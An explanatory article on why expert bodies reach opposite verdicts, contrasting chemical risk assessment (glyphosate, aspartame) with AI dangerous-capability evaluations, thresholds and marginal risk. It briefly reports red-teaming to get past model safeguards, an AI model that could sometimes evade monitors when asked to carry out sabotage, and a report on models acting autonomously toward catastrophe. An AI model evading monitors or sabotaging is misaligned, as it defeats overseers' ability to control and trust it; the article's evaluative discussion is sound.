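# Why expert bodies reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence of dangerous AI capabilities

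## How evidence becomes a verdict, in chemicals and in AI

Societies leave many judgements about danger to expert bodies, such as government agencies, scientific institutes, company teams and independent evaluators. Each body collects and weighs evidence, then announces a verdict that regulators, companies and the public act on. In chemical regulation, competent agencies have for decades reached opposite verdicts from much the same studies. The people who test whether AI models could help cause serious harm have begun to disagree in the same way.

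In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The nonprofit evaluator METR saw a private version of the same report and judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

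Expert bodies reach a verdict through a series of steps, and two bodies can disagree at any of them. Both conflicts could therefore have arisen without anyone making a mistake or lying.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is the ability of a thing to cause harm under some circumstances. Risk is the probability and severity of harm given actual exposure, which is how much of the hazard reaches people. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) illustrates the difference in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. A tiger is the same hazard in a zoo enclosure as in the wild, but a visitor behind the barrier runs a far smaller risk than a hiker who meets one on a path.

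For a chemical, exposure means how much of it people encounter, for how long and how often. For AI, it means who can use a capability, with what other resources, and how often they try. A model that can troubleshoot a virology experiment has that ability whether its users are ten vetted scientists or a hundred million strangers, but the risks are very different. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although safety engineers mean different things by them.

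### The four steps of chemical risk assessment

Chemical assessors mostly follow a scheme that the US National Research Council published in 1983. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still bases its framework on it.

Assessors first ask whether exposure to a substance can increase the incidence of some harm, such as cancer or birth defects. This step is called hazard identification. Controlled studies on people would provide the best evidence, but they are usually unethical. Assessors therefore rely on surveys of human populations, which seldom include accurate measurements of exposure, and on animal experiments, which are well controlled but don't test the effects on humans.

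Next, assessors work out how the harm varies with the dose. EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* describes two ways of doing it. If the substance seems to be harmless below some threshold, assessors take the highest dose at which the test animals fared no worse than the untreated ones and divide it by uncertainty factors, generally 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Suppose (the figure is invented) that rats show no ill effect at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Then

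reference value = 50 / (10 × 10) = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

A reference value is the daily intake that an agency judges to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime. EPA acknowledges that the uncertainty in this value spans perhaps a factor of ten, so two agencies could publish noticeably different values without either making a mistake.

If the substance seems to have no safe threshold, EPA instead draws a straight line from the observed data down to zero dose. Every exposure then carries some risk, however small, and EPA calculates it as cancer risk = exposure × slope factor, with the slope factor being the steepness of the line. EPA also typically uses the straight line by default when how a carcinogen causes cancer is poorly understood.

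In exposure assessment, assessors measure or estimate how much of the substance people come into contact with, how often and for how long. If nobody has released the chemical yet, they have to forecast this. Finally, in risk characterisation, they combine the findings and judge whether there is a risk, what is uncertain and which choices are matters of policy.

IARC stops after hazard identification. In the preamble to its Monographs, the volumes in which it publishes its classifications, IARC (2019) explains that it identifies cancer hazards even where the risks appear low, partly because exposure may be widespread at low levels and partly because exposure in many populations is undocumented. Its working groups describe who is exposed to the substance, but they do not calculate how many cancers that exposure will cause. In 2019 IARC changed the phrase "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" in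 the series title to "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

EPA is more confusing because its documents stop at different steps. Its Integrated Science Assessments stop at hazard identification, its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) assessments continue to dose and response, and its pesticide reviews cover all four steps. BfR also completes all four. Even then, the assessors do not make the law. EUFIC's *What are food safety risk assessments and why are they used?* explains that in European food safety, EFSA and the international committee JECFA assess risks, while the European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states decide whether to act.

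### Dangerous-capability evaluations

AI's closest equivalent to a toxicology study is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes tests of a model's outputs alone from tests of what people manage to do with the model. Four forms of evaluation are common.

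Question benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They are cheap and repeatable, and models now do very well on them. According to a post from METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a high score doesn't show whether people could already find the same information with a web search.

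In agent tasks, evaluators give a model tools and a goal, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and check whether it succeeds. The result depends heavily on the supporting software around the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of vulnerabilities in an initial benchmark. After other researchers built better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

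Red-teaming usually means that testers try to get past a model's safeguards and extract what it is supposed to withhold, though CSET warns that people now use the term for several different exercises. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill.

Controlled trials measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Some trials use on-screen tasks, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Others use laboratory tasks, as in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 novices worked at the bench for eight weeks.

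Uplift is still not the same as risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters surveyed thought that a future finding of fivefold uplift would go with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Researchers don't stage biological attacks to see whether a model helps, so all of these tests measure a stand-in for the harm. In the four chemical steps (an analogy, not an official scheme), most of the tests are close to hazard identification, and information about exposure has to come from other sources.

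### Who issues verdicts on AI

Developers issue many of the verdicts in AI. Companies such as Anthropic test their own models and set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards apply. They also publish reports on the remaining danger. In an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

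The UK and US governments have institutes that test advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Independent evaluators such as METR also test models and review what developers have written about themselves.

Review panels are normal in chemicals. In an IARC working group, outside scientists meet for about eight days and try to reach consensus. The best-known panel in AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs for the International AI Safety Report, surveys the evidence in general and does not give verdicts on particular models. AI also lacks the division of labour found in European food safety, so the same developer can write the threshold, run the test, announce the verdict and decide on release.

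### Five questions for two conflicting verdicts

A reader who holds two conflicting verdicts can find where they part by putting the same questions to each body:

1. What question did it answer?
2. What evidence did it admit?
3. How did it weigh that evidence?
4. Who bore the burden of proof?
5. Who judged, and with what at stake?

Asking the questions in this order saves work because, if two bodies answered different questions, the conflict may be resolved before anyone needs to examine the data. The dispute about Anthropic's research speed is a good first exercise because asking each one reveals something.

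METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models under review was low. They disagreed about whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross a threshold meant as an early warning. Someone who had heard only that METR disputed the report would probably assume, wrongly, that they disagreed about the danger itself.

What people call "the same evidence" is often only partly the same. Anthropic knew everything it had measured. METR saw the private version of the report and other non-public data, and the public saw less than either. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version, thought that figure more likely too high than too low, and conceded that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". Alongside its review, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*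 (2026), from which Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outside readers can therefore learn METR's conclusion but cannot follow most of how METR reached it.

Verdicts can also differ because they cover different dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further than METR's review and concluded that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only its public version. That study ran to October, whereas METR's review concerned the models of mid-July. Some of the difference between "not yet" and "already" may simply reflect three months of progress.

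On weighing, the numbers were very close. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are true, but a sharp line at two makes a choice of wording look like a factual disagreement.

An earlier review had revealed a deeper disagreement about how much weight to give evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. Two bodies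 can therefore reach the same verdict while disagreeing about the evidence for it.

The burden of proof is the rule for which conclusion stands when the evidence does not settle the matter. Because the estimate of 1.97 is uncertain, Anthropic is under the threshold if critics must prove that it crossed, but would have difficulty if it had to prove that it did not. The rule matters even more for tests of what a model can do because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, a successful test establishes that a model has a capability, while a failed one is weak evidence that it lacks it. Evaluators may not have found the right way to bring the capability out. EPA's straight line for poorly understood carcinogens is a chemical example of such a rule, chosen in advance for cases where too little is known.

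The last question is who judged the evidence. A conflict of interest is a financial, institutional or personal stake that could influence an assessor's judgement. IARC lets experts with such a stake contribute knowledge at its meetings but bars them from the evaluation. Anthropic assessed its own models and had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. Such a stake is a reason to check the earlier answers more carefully, but it does not by itself show that any of them is wrong.

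## Establish which question each body answered: aspartame

On 14 July 2023 two expert bodies announced verdicts on aspartame, a sweetener used in diet drinks, chewing gum and yogurt since the 1980s. IARC classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". JECFA, the food-additive committee that the World Health Organization (WHO) runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reaffirmed that people can safely consume up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day. Both verdicts appeared in the same press release, IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023).

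IARC and JECFA can mostly both be believed about aspartame, because they asked different questions. IARC asked whether aspartame can cause cancer at all, and JECFA asked whether it harms people in the amounts they eat and drink.

### What each body reviewed

The two bodies worked from nearly the same evidence, so it is easier to see how their different questions affected their verdicts. IARC's working group of 25 scientists met in Lyon from 6 to 13 June, and JECFA's panel met in Geneva two weeks later. According to IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023), IARC told JECFA its result in confidence before publication, and three JECFA members observed the Lyon meeting.

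IARC's groups may use only publicly available studies, whereas JECFA may also read unpublished ones that companies carried out for regulators. This difference, which would matter a great deal for many chemicals, mattered less for aspartame. IARC's *Aspartame, methyleugenol, and isoeugenol* (2024) explains that EFSA had put the material from its own 2011 call for data online, so the working group could read it there.

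The two reviews differed more in scope. IARC's group considered only cancer, but it covered any kind of contact with aspartame, including at work. JECFA considered every health effect, from diabetes to fertility, but only from aspartame in food and drink. It also estimated how much aspartame people consume and compared that with its intake limit.

### What they concluded about the human studies

IARC based its classification on evidence about liver cancer. Only three studies allowed its working group to look for a link between aspartame and that disease. In all three, researchers asked people how many artificially sweetened drinks they consumed and did not measure aspartame itself. The group accepted this as a good stand-in because aspartame was the main sweetener in those drinks in the countries and years studied.

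The effects were small. JECFA's *Evaluation of certain food additives* (2023) reports that in a European study with 101 cases of liver cancer, each extra 330 ml serving a week was associated with a 6% higher risk (plausible range 3% to 9%). A US study found a 13% higher risk, but only among people with diabetes and only in the first 12 years of follow-up. The remaining study, also American, counted deaths from liver cancer instead of new cases.

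Both bodies recognised that something other than aspartame could explain these results. For example, people with diabetes get liver cancer more often and also have a reason to choose diet drinks. IARC therefore called the human evidence "limited". Under IARC's rules, this means a causal explanation is credible, but the group could not rule out chance, bias or confounding (a third factor that affects both the habit and the disease) with reasonable confidence. JECFA called the evidence "not convincing". In their joint summary, the two bodies treat these phrases as expressing the same judgement.

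The two phrases are compatible, since a link can be credible without the evidence for it being convincing. But JECFA was more sceptical than IARC. It counted the reliance on diet drinks as a weakness, whereas IARC had accepted it. It also gave weight to the fact that aspartame breaks down completely in the gut into phenylalanine, aspartic acid and methanol, which ordinary foods release in larger amounts.

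The two bodies disagreed more about the animal studies. JECFA reviewed 12 feeding studies, and the only positive results came from Soffritti and colleagues at the Ramazzini Institute in Italy, who let their rats and mice die naturally instead of ending the experiment after two years. JECFA objected that old rodents often get cancer anyway, decided it could not use these results, and concluded that there was "no concern for carcinogenicity in animals". IARC's group also had doubts, partly because the researchers had not allowed for pups from the same litter resembling one another, but it still counted the studies as limited evidence. A minority of the group considered the animal evidence sufficient and wanted to classify aspartame as "probably carcinogenic". The press release describes the two reviews as "complementary", which is fair about the questions they addressed but leaves out this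 disagreement.

### From rats to cans

JECFA's acceptable daily intake is a reference value, and the committee derived it in the usual way. In a two-year study, rats that ate 4,000 milligrams per kilogram a day showed no ill effects. JECFA divided by the standard uncertainty factor of 100:

4,000 / 100 = 40 milligrams per kilogram a day.

As 4,000 was the highest dose in the study, the harmless dose for rats may be higher still. For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, the limit comes to

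40 × 70 = 2,800 milligrams a day.

A can of diet drink contains 200 or 300 milligrams of aspartame, so the limit in cans is

2,800 / 300 ≈ 9 cans, or 2,800 / 200 = 14 cans.

The adult would exceed the limit only by drinking more than that every day, assuming no aspartame from other food. The limit depends on body weight, so a 20-kilogram child reaches it at 800 milligrams, or roughly three to four cans. JECFA estimated that children with high intakes get no more than about 20 milligrams per kilogram a day, half the limit, and that adults with high intakes get about 12.

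All this is reassuring only if the limit is right, and one large study gives some reason to question it. NutriNet-Santé, which followed about 100,000 people in France, found a 15% higher risk of cancer among heavier consumers of aspartame than among non-consumers. The heavier consumers averaged only 47 milligrams a day, about a sixtieth of the limit for a 70-kilogram adult (the joint summary's "20 or 40 times lower" does not fit its own figures). If aspartame caused the extra cancers, drinking fewer than nine cans a day would be no assurance of safety.

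There are good reasons to doubt that it did. The lighter consumers averaged about 3 milligrams a day, a fifteenth as much, yet their risk was 12% higher, almost the same increase. The association also weakened and lost statistical significance when the researchers kept only the participants with the best dietary records, although a smaller sample makes losing significance more likely. JECFA's verdict on risk therefore depends on a judgement about the human studies as well as the arithmetic.

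### What IARC's groups rank

IARC sorts substances and other agents into four groups according to how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer.

| Group | Label | What usually puts an agent there | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence from human studies | Tobacco smoking, processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong evidence that the agent acts as carcinogens do | Red meat, methyleugenol |
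| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three | Aspartame, isoeugenol |
| 3 | Not classifiable | None of the above | Saccharin |

Group 3 does not mean that an agent is safe. It often means that researchers have not studied it enough.

IARC can place agents in the same group for different reasons. Aspartame is in Group 2B because of limited evidence that it causes liver cancer in humans. Isoeugenol, a flavouring that occurs in many plants, is there because of sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, while IARC's *Summary of final evaluations* (2024) lists the human evidence as inadequate.

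Potency, meaning how much cancer a given amount causes, doesn't affect the ranking. Processed meat and tobacco smoking are both in Group 1 because the evidence that each causes cancer is convincing. For processed meat, the cancer is colorectal, according to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026). The effects differ greatly in size. Harvard's Nutrition Source's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic* cites an 18% higher risk of colorectal cancer for each 50 grams of processed meat a day, roughly one hot dog, whereas smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold. The 2012 estimates it quotes attribute about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to processed meat and about a million to tobacco.

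A more dangerous substance can even rank lower than a less dangerous one. Millions of people eat bacon, so epidemiologists have enough data to detect a small effect with confidence. A far more potent chemical that only a few hundred factory workers have ever handled might stay in Group 2B for decades because there are too few people to study.

### Why the bodies ask different questions

Neither body was free to choose its question in 2023. Under IARC's rules, working groups may not extrapolate risks to doses lower than those in the data, and they make no recommendations about regulation. JECFA reviewed aspartame again at the request of the Codex Committee on Food Additives, which works on international limits for additives in food. That committee needs a number to decide how much sweetener a soft drink may contain, and the classification "possibly carcinogenic" doesn't provide one.

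Legislators have made the same choice between hazard and risk, with greater consequences. The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from treating a food additive as safe once it finds that the additive causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. A parallel clause covers colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke permission for the dye Red No. 3 in food because high doses had caused tumours in male rats. The agency explained that the tumours arose in a way that does not occur in humans, but the clause still required it to act.

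Under a law like this, the decision would depend entirely on the disputed question of whether aspartame caused the tumours in Soffritti's rodents. If the FDA found that it did, the number of cans a person drinks would be irrelevant.

The European Union's 2009 pesticide law screens active ingredients against cut-off criteria, then puts those that pass through an ordinary risk assessment. The criteria bar approval of any ingredient that the EU has classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen, unless people's exposure to it is negligible, as it might be in a closed system. The law also allows a narrow, temporary exception when farmers cannot control a serious threat to crops by other means.

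Under US pesticide law, EPA registers a pesticide if it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects", and the agency must consider economic, social and environmental costs and benefits when deciding what is unreasonable. The test for residues in food is stricter. Since 1996, EPA has had to find a "reasonable certainty" that they will do no harm. In the same reform, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause.

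A hypothetical weedkiller, used on a crop that people do not eat, clearly causes tumours in mice and rats. Farm workers absorb a little of it, and there is no good substitute. European regulators would probably have to refuse it, while EPA could register it and require gloves and protective clothing, even though the two might agree about every fact.

### The case for each framing

Hazard-based judgements are most attractive where nobody knows much about exposure. Even for aspartame, one of the most studied additives in the world, JECFA had no intake estimates from WHO's African region, one from the Eastern Mediterranean and two from South-East Asia. The committee assumed that people there consume amounts within the range found elsewhere, which is probably true of a sweetener but would be a much bolder assumption about an industrial solvent. Exposure can also change quickly when companies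 find new uses for a chemical, while the hazard stays the same.

A hazard finding does not show how large a risk is. When IARC classified processed meat in 2015, Euronews (2015) reported the complaint that the agency had already linked sunshine, wine, coffee, grilled food and night work with cancer. A person who tried to avoid them all equally would waste much effort on small dangers. A regulator who banned every carcinogen regardless of dose could push manufacturers towards substitutes that are worse in other ways.

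Critics also say the labels mislead the public. In ISA's *Response to World Health Organization Reviews of Aspartame*, the International Sweeteners Association called IARC's review "potentially confusing for consumers" because the review does not consider intake. The association represents an industry that sells sweeteners, so it has an interest in making this complaint, but the complaint has merit. In everyday English, people use "possibly" and "probably" to say how likely something is to happen. Under IARC's rules the words have "no quantitative significance", but hardly anyone who sees the headline will have read the rules. This is a strong argument for different labels but a much weaker one against ranking the evidence, because researchers and regulators need the ranking to decide what to investigate next.

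A risk assessment, by contrast, answers what consumers and food regulators want to know. Robin May, chief scientific adviser at the UK's Food Standards Agency, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC and JEFCA summary on aspartame* that JECFA's findings supported the agency's view that aspartame is safe at permitted levels. In September 2026 EFSA concluded that a related sweetener, the salt of aspartame and acesulfame, is safe at current levels of exposure. Gavilán and Muniesa report in *La EFSA confirma la seguridad del aspartamo en los niveles actuales* that this review also covered the aspartame studies published since 2013 and confirmed the limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram.

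But such an answer depends on a chain of estimates. JECFA used a conventional factor of 100 to extrapolate from rats to people, and estimated real diets from food diaries and questionnaires. The final figure looks more exact than any of these estimates. Where the law also weighs benefits, the answer can be criticized as unfair too, because the farm worker who absorbs the weedkiller may not be the person who profits from it.

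### A test for conflicting verdicts

You can check whether two verdicts conflict by restating both as answers to one body's question, and then as answers to the other body's question.

IARC found credible but limited evidence that aspartame can cause cancer in people. JECFA acknowledged that some studies reported more cancer among consumers, but did not find them convincing. Only JECFA answered whether an adult who drinks two cans of diet cola a day should worry about cancer, because IARC did not assess the risk at any particular intake. JECFA's answer is no, since two cans contain at most 600 milligrams of aspartame, against a daily limit of 2,800. The Irish food regulator made the same distinction on the day of the announcement. FSAI's *Aspartame* (2023) describes IARC's subject as the strength of the evidence that aspartame could cause cancer, and JECFA's as the risk to the public from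 its use in food.

If both answers can be true, the conflict came from the bodies' wording or mandates. Both can be true for aspartame, because there may be a credible but unproven suspicion about the sweetener even if two cans a day give no cause for concern.

The test also identifies disagreements that the difference in mandates does not explain. If asked whether aspartame caused the tumours in Soffritti's rats and mice, a minority of IARC's group would say yes, the majority would say that the studies suggest it but are not good enough to settle it, and JECFA would say that the results are of uncertain relevance. Those answers conflict, and only an examination of the studies could reconcile them. For some chemicals, the main verdicts conflict in the same way. IARC and EFSA both asked whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard, and IARC answered "probably" while EFSA answered "unlikely".

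## Separate findings about what an AI model can do from findings about how likely harm is

AI developers often judge both the hazard and the risk of a model in the same document, and readers can easily mistake one verdict for the other. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, the highest in the company's rules and one no earlier OpenAI model had reached. In the same announcement, the company judged that Astra's safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and it released the model two days later.

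Both verdicts can be true because they rest on different evidence. OpenAI tested Astra's ability by having it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. To judge the risk, the company looked at the safeguards that limit public access to that ability. In tests designed to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also added automated monitors and initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

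A critic could accept the first verdict but reject the second. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the other safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5% of those requests, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Because this dispute is about risk, Astra's scores at breaking into browsers would not help either side.

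A verdict is about hazard, meaning what the model can do, if it would stay the same whether the developer gave the model to ten vetted scientists or a hundred million strangers. If it could change, it is about risk, meaning how likely harm is. OpenAI's "Critical" rating would stay the same, so it is a finding about hazard, but OpenAI's approval of a model for release might change, which makes it a finding about risk. By this test, Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage gave a risk verdict, while a trial that measures how much a model helps novices in a laboratory contributes to a hazard verdict.

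### What the capability thresholds measure

Most companies' safety policies contain capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it still applied to Astra.

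All three have a threshold for models that could help people with modest skills or resources to make biological or chemical weapons:

| Company | What the model must be able to do | Compared with what | What the company then judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated | Whether individuals and small teams have become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
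| OpenAI ("High" level) | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Google | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | Whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable |

The second column is mostly about hazard and the last is about risk. Google separates the two most explicitly. In its "inherent risk assessment", Google examines what the model could contribute without safeguards, so this is mostly a hazard test despite the name. A model that reaches no threshold passes, because it lacks the abilities that a severe attack would require. If the model reaches a threshold, Google carries out a "residual risk assessment" before release, in which it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it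 will release the model, what rival models can do and how often people have attempted such misuse.

The boundary is less clear than these names suggest. Google's biology threshold mentions expected harm, which depends on how many people try to cause it. Two evaluators with identical test results could therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold because they assumed different numbers of attackers. OpenAI considered some questions of risk when it chose which abilities to track. Among other criteria, an ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its biology threshold depends only on what the model can help a novice do.

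Thresholds for AI research are the hardest to classify. Google's first one applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster as a result. Whether a model meets it can therefore depend on how heavily a company uses the model. Anthropic labels the relevant column of its policy "capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The dispute about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress was thus about how the company used its models as well as what they could do.

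Anthropic publishes its risk verdicts in separate Risk Reports every three to six months. For each threat, the company has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. These reports contain Anthropic's assessment of the danger to the public, while the threshold only indicates when stronger protections are due.

The European Union's AI Act uses a different sort of threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. A regulator can apply this threshold before anyone has tested the model or estimated any harm. EU chemical law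 similarly requires companies to register substances that they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. The AI Act's threshold may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, particularly as developers learn to get more ability out of the same computation. Exceeding it is therefore a reason to assess a model and should never count as the result of an assessment.

### How a capability becomes a risk

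Risk modelling is a way to estimate how much harm a capability will lead to. Modellers choose a scenario, such as a small group trying to release a pathogen, and list what the group has to do. They estimate the group's chance of completing each step with and without the AI model, then estimate how many groups will try and how much harm would result if one succeeded.

All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that an attacker has to plan the attack, obtain the materials, produce the pathogen and release it without being caught, and has a 10% chance of managing each step after completing the ones before. The chance of success is

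0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

An AI model now raises the chance of producing a workable plan from 10% to 30% and changes nothing else:

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The attacker is three times as likely to succeed. But even if the model made planning completely reliable, the chance of success would reach only 0.1%, because the other steps would be as hard as before. A model can therefore become very good at one part of a task without making the whole task easy.

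How much the increase matters depends on how many people try. The model adds 0.02 percentage points, or 0.0002, to each attempt's chance of success. With 10 attempts a year, it adds

10 × 0.0002 = 0.002 expected successes a year,

or one extra success every 500 years. With 1,000 attempts a year, it adds

1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2 expected successes a year,

or one every five years. If a successful attack killed 10,000 people, the difference would be between 20 and 2,000 expected deaths a year.

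Two expert bodies could therefore accept the same tests and the same threefold increase, yet one could call the risk low and the other high. Their disagreement would be about the number of attempts, and another test of the model's biological knowledge would not resolve it.

An average over all attackers can also mislead, because the same help is more useful to some than to others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a gate at the point where a harm becomes feasible and a ladder that each actor must climb to reach it. The money, equipment and expertise of states, criminal organisations and laboratories already provide much of the ladder, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment is almost no use to someone without centrifuges,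 but a state with nuclear facilities and trained staff may be able to use much more advanced help.

Musheno gives an example from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 viable viruses. The work required experts, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory work, so it is weak evidence of what a malicious novice could do. A well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider could gain far more from the same technology.

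In the invented example, suppose 10 skilled teams try each year and the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 expected successes, as many as it added for 1,000 amateurs. A risk assessment that counts only the amateurs would leave out this increase, and a trial that recruits only novices can't measure it.

Some of these inputs are much better supported than others. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps with a particular step in a controlled trial, but they have to rely on past incidents and expert opinion to estimate the number of attempts and the harm a successful one would cause. Google acknowledges that its assessments of remaining risk use "expert-driven estimates" and often involve subjective analysis.

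### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the risk from existing tools. The 0.002 and 0.2 extra successes above are marginal risks, while the total number of expected successes also includes those that would have happened without the model. The size of the marginal risk depends on what counts as an existing tool.

For its biology threshold, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold for entirely new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, the comparisons include everything that newer AI has added. When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, however, it may also consider other models on the market. According to its framework, if those models are similarly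 capable and have few safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk.

Suppose (again an invented case) that five companies offer equally good models, each of which would raise an attacker's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%. Each model triples the chance compared with a world without AI, but adds nothing if the other four are already available, because an attacker turned away by one company could go to another. All five companies could truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, even though attackers were three times as likely to succeed as before.

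Comparing a model with its rivals is still reasonable for some decisions. If four unprotected models are already available, strict limits on a fifth will inconvenience its users without stopping many attackers. But the comparison cannot show that the overall risk is acceptable.

Anthropic changed its position on pausing in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, but if every developer makes it, none will pause.

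Anthropic's current policy limits how far the company can rely on marginal risk. The company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. To interpret a finding of "low marginal risk", a reader therefore needs to know which tools the assessor used for comparison and how large the total risk is.

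### What biology benchmarks can show

Much of the published evidence on biological weapons comes from question benchmarks, which measure only an early part of the chain from knowledge to harm. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed what eight developers had published. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

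Some benchmarks are much closer to laboratory work than others. Ho and Berg thought that many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark resembled a science quiz. Part of LAB-Bench tests whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. The Virology Capabilities Test is more demanding, with questions about fixing failed experiments that often require practical knowledge scientists seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%.

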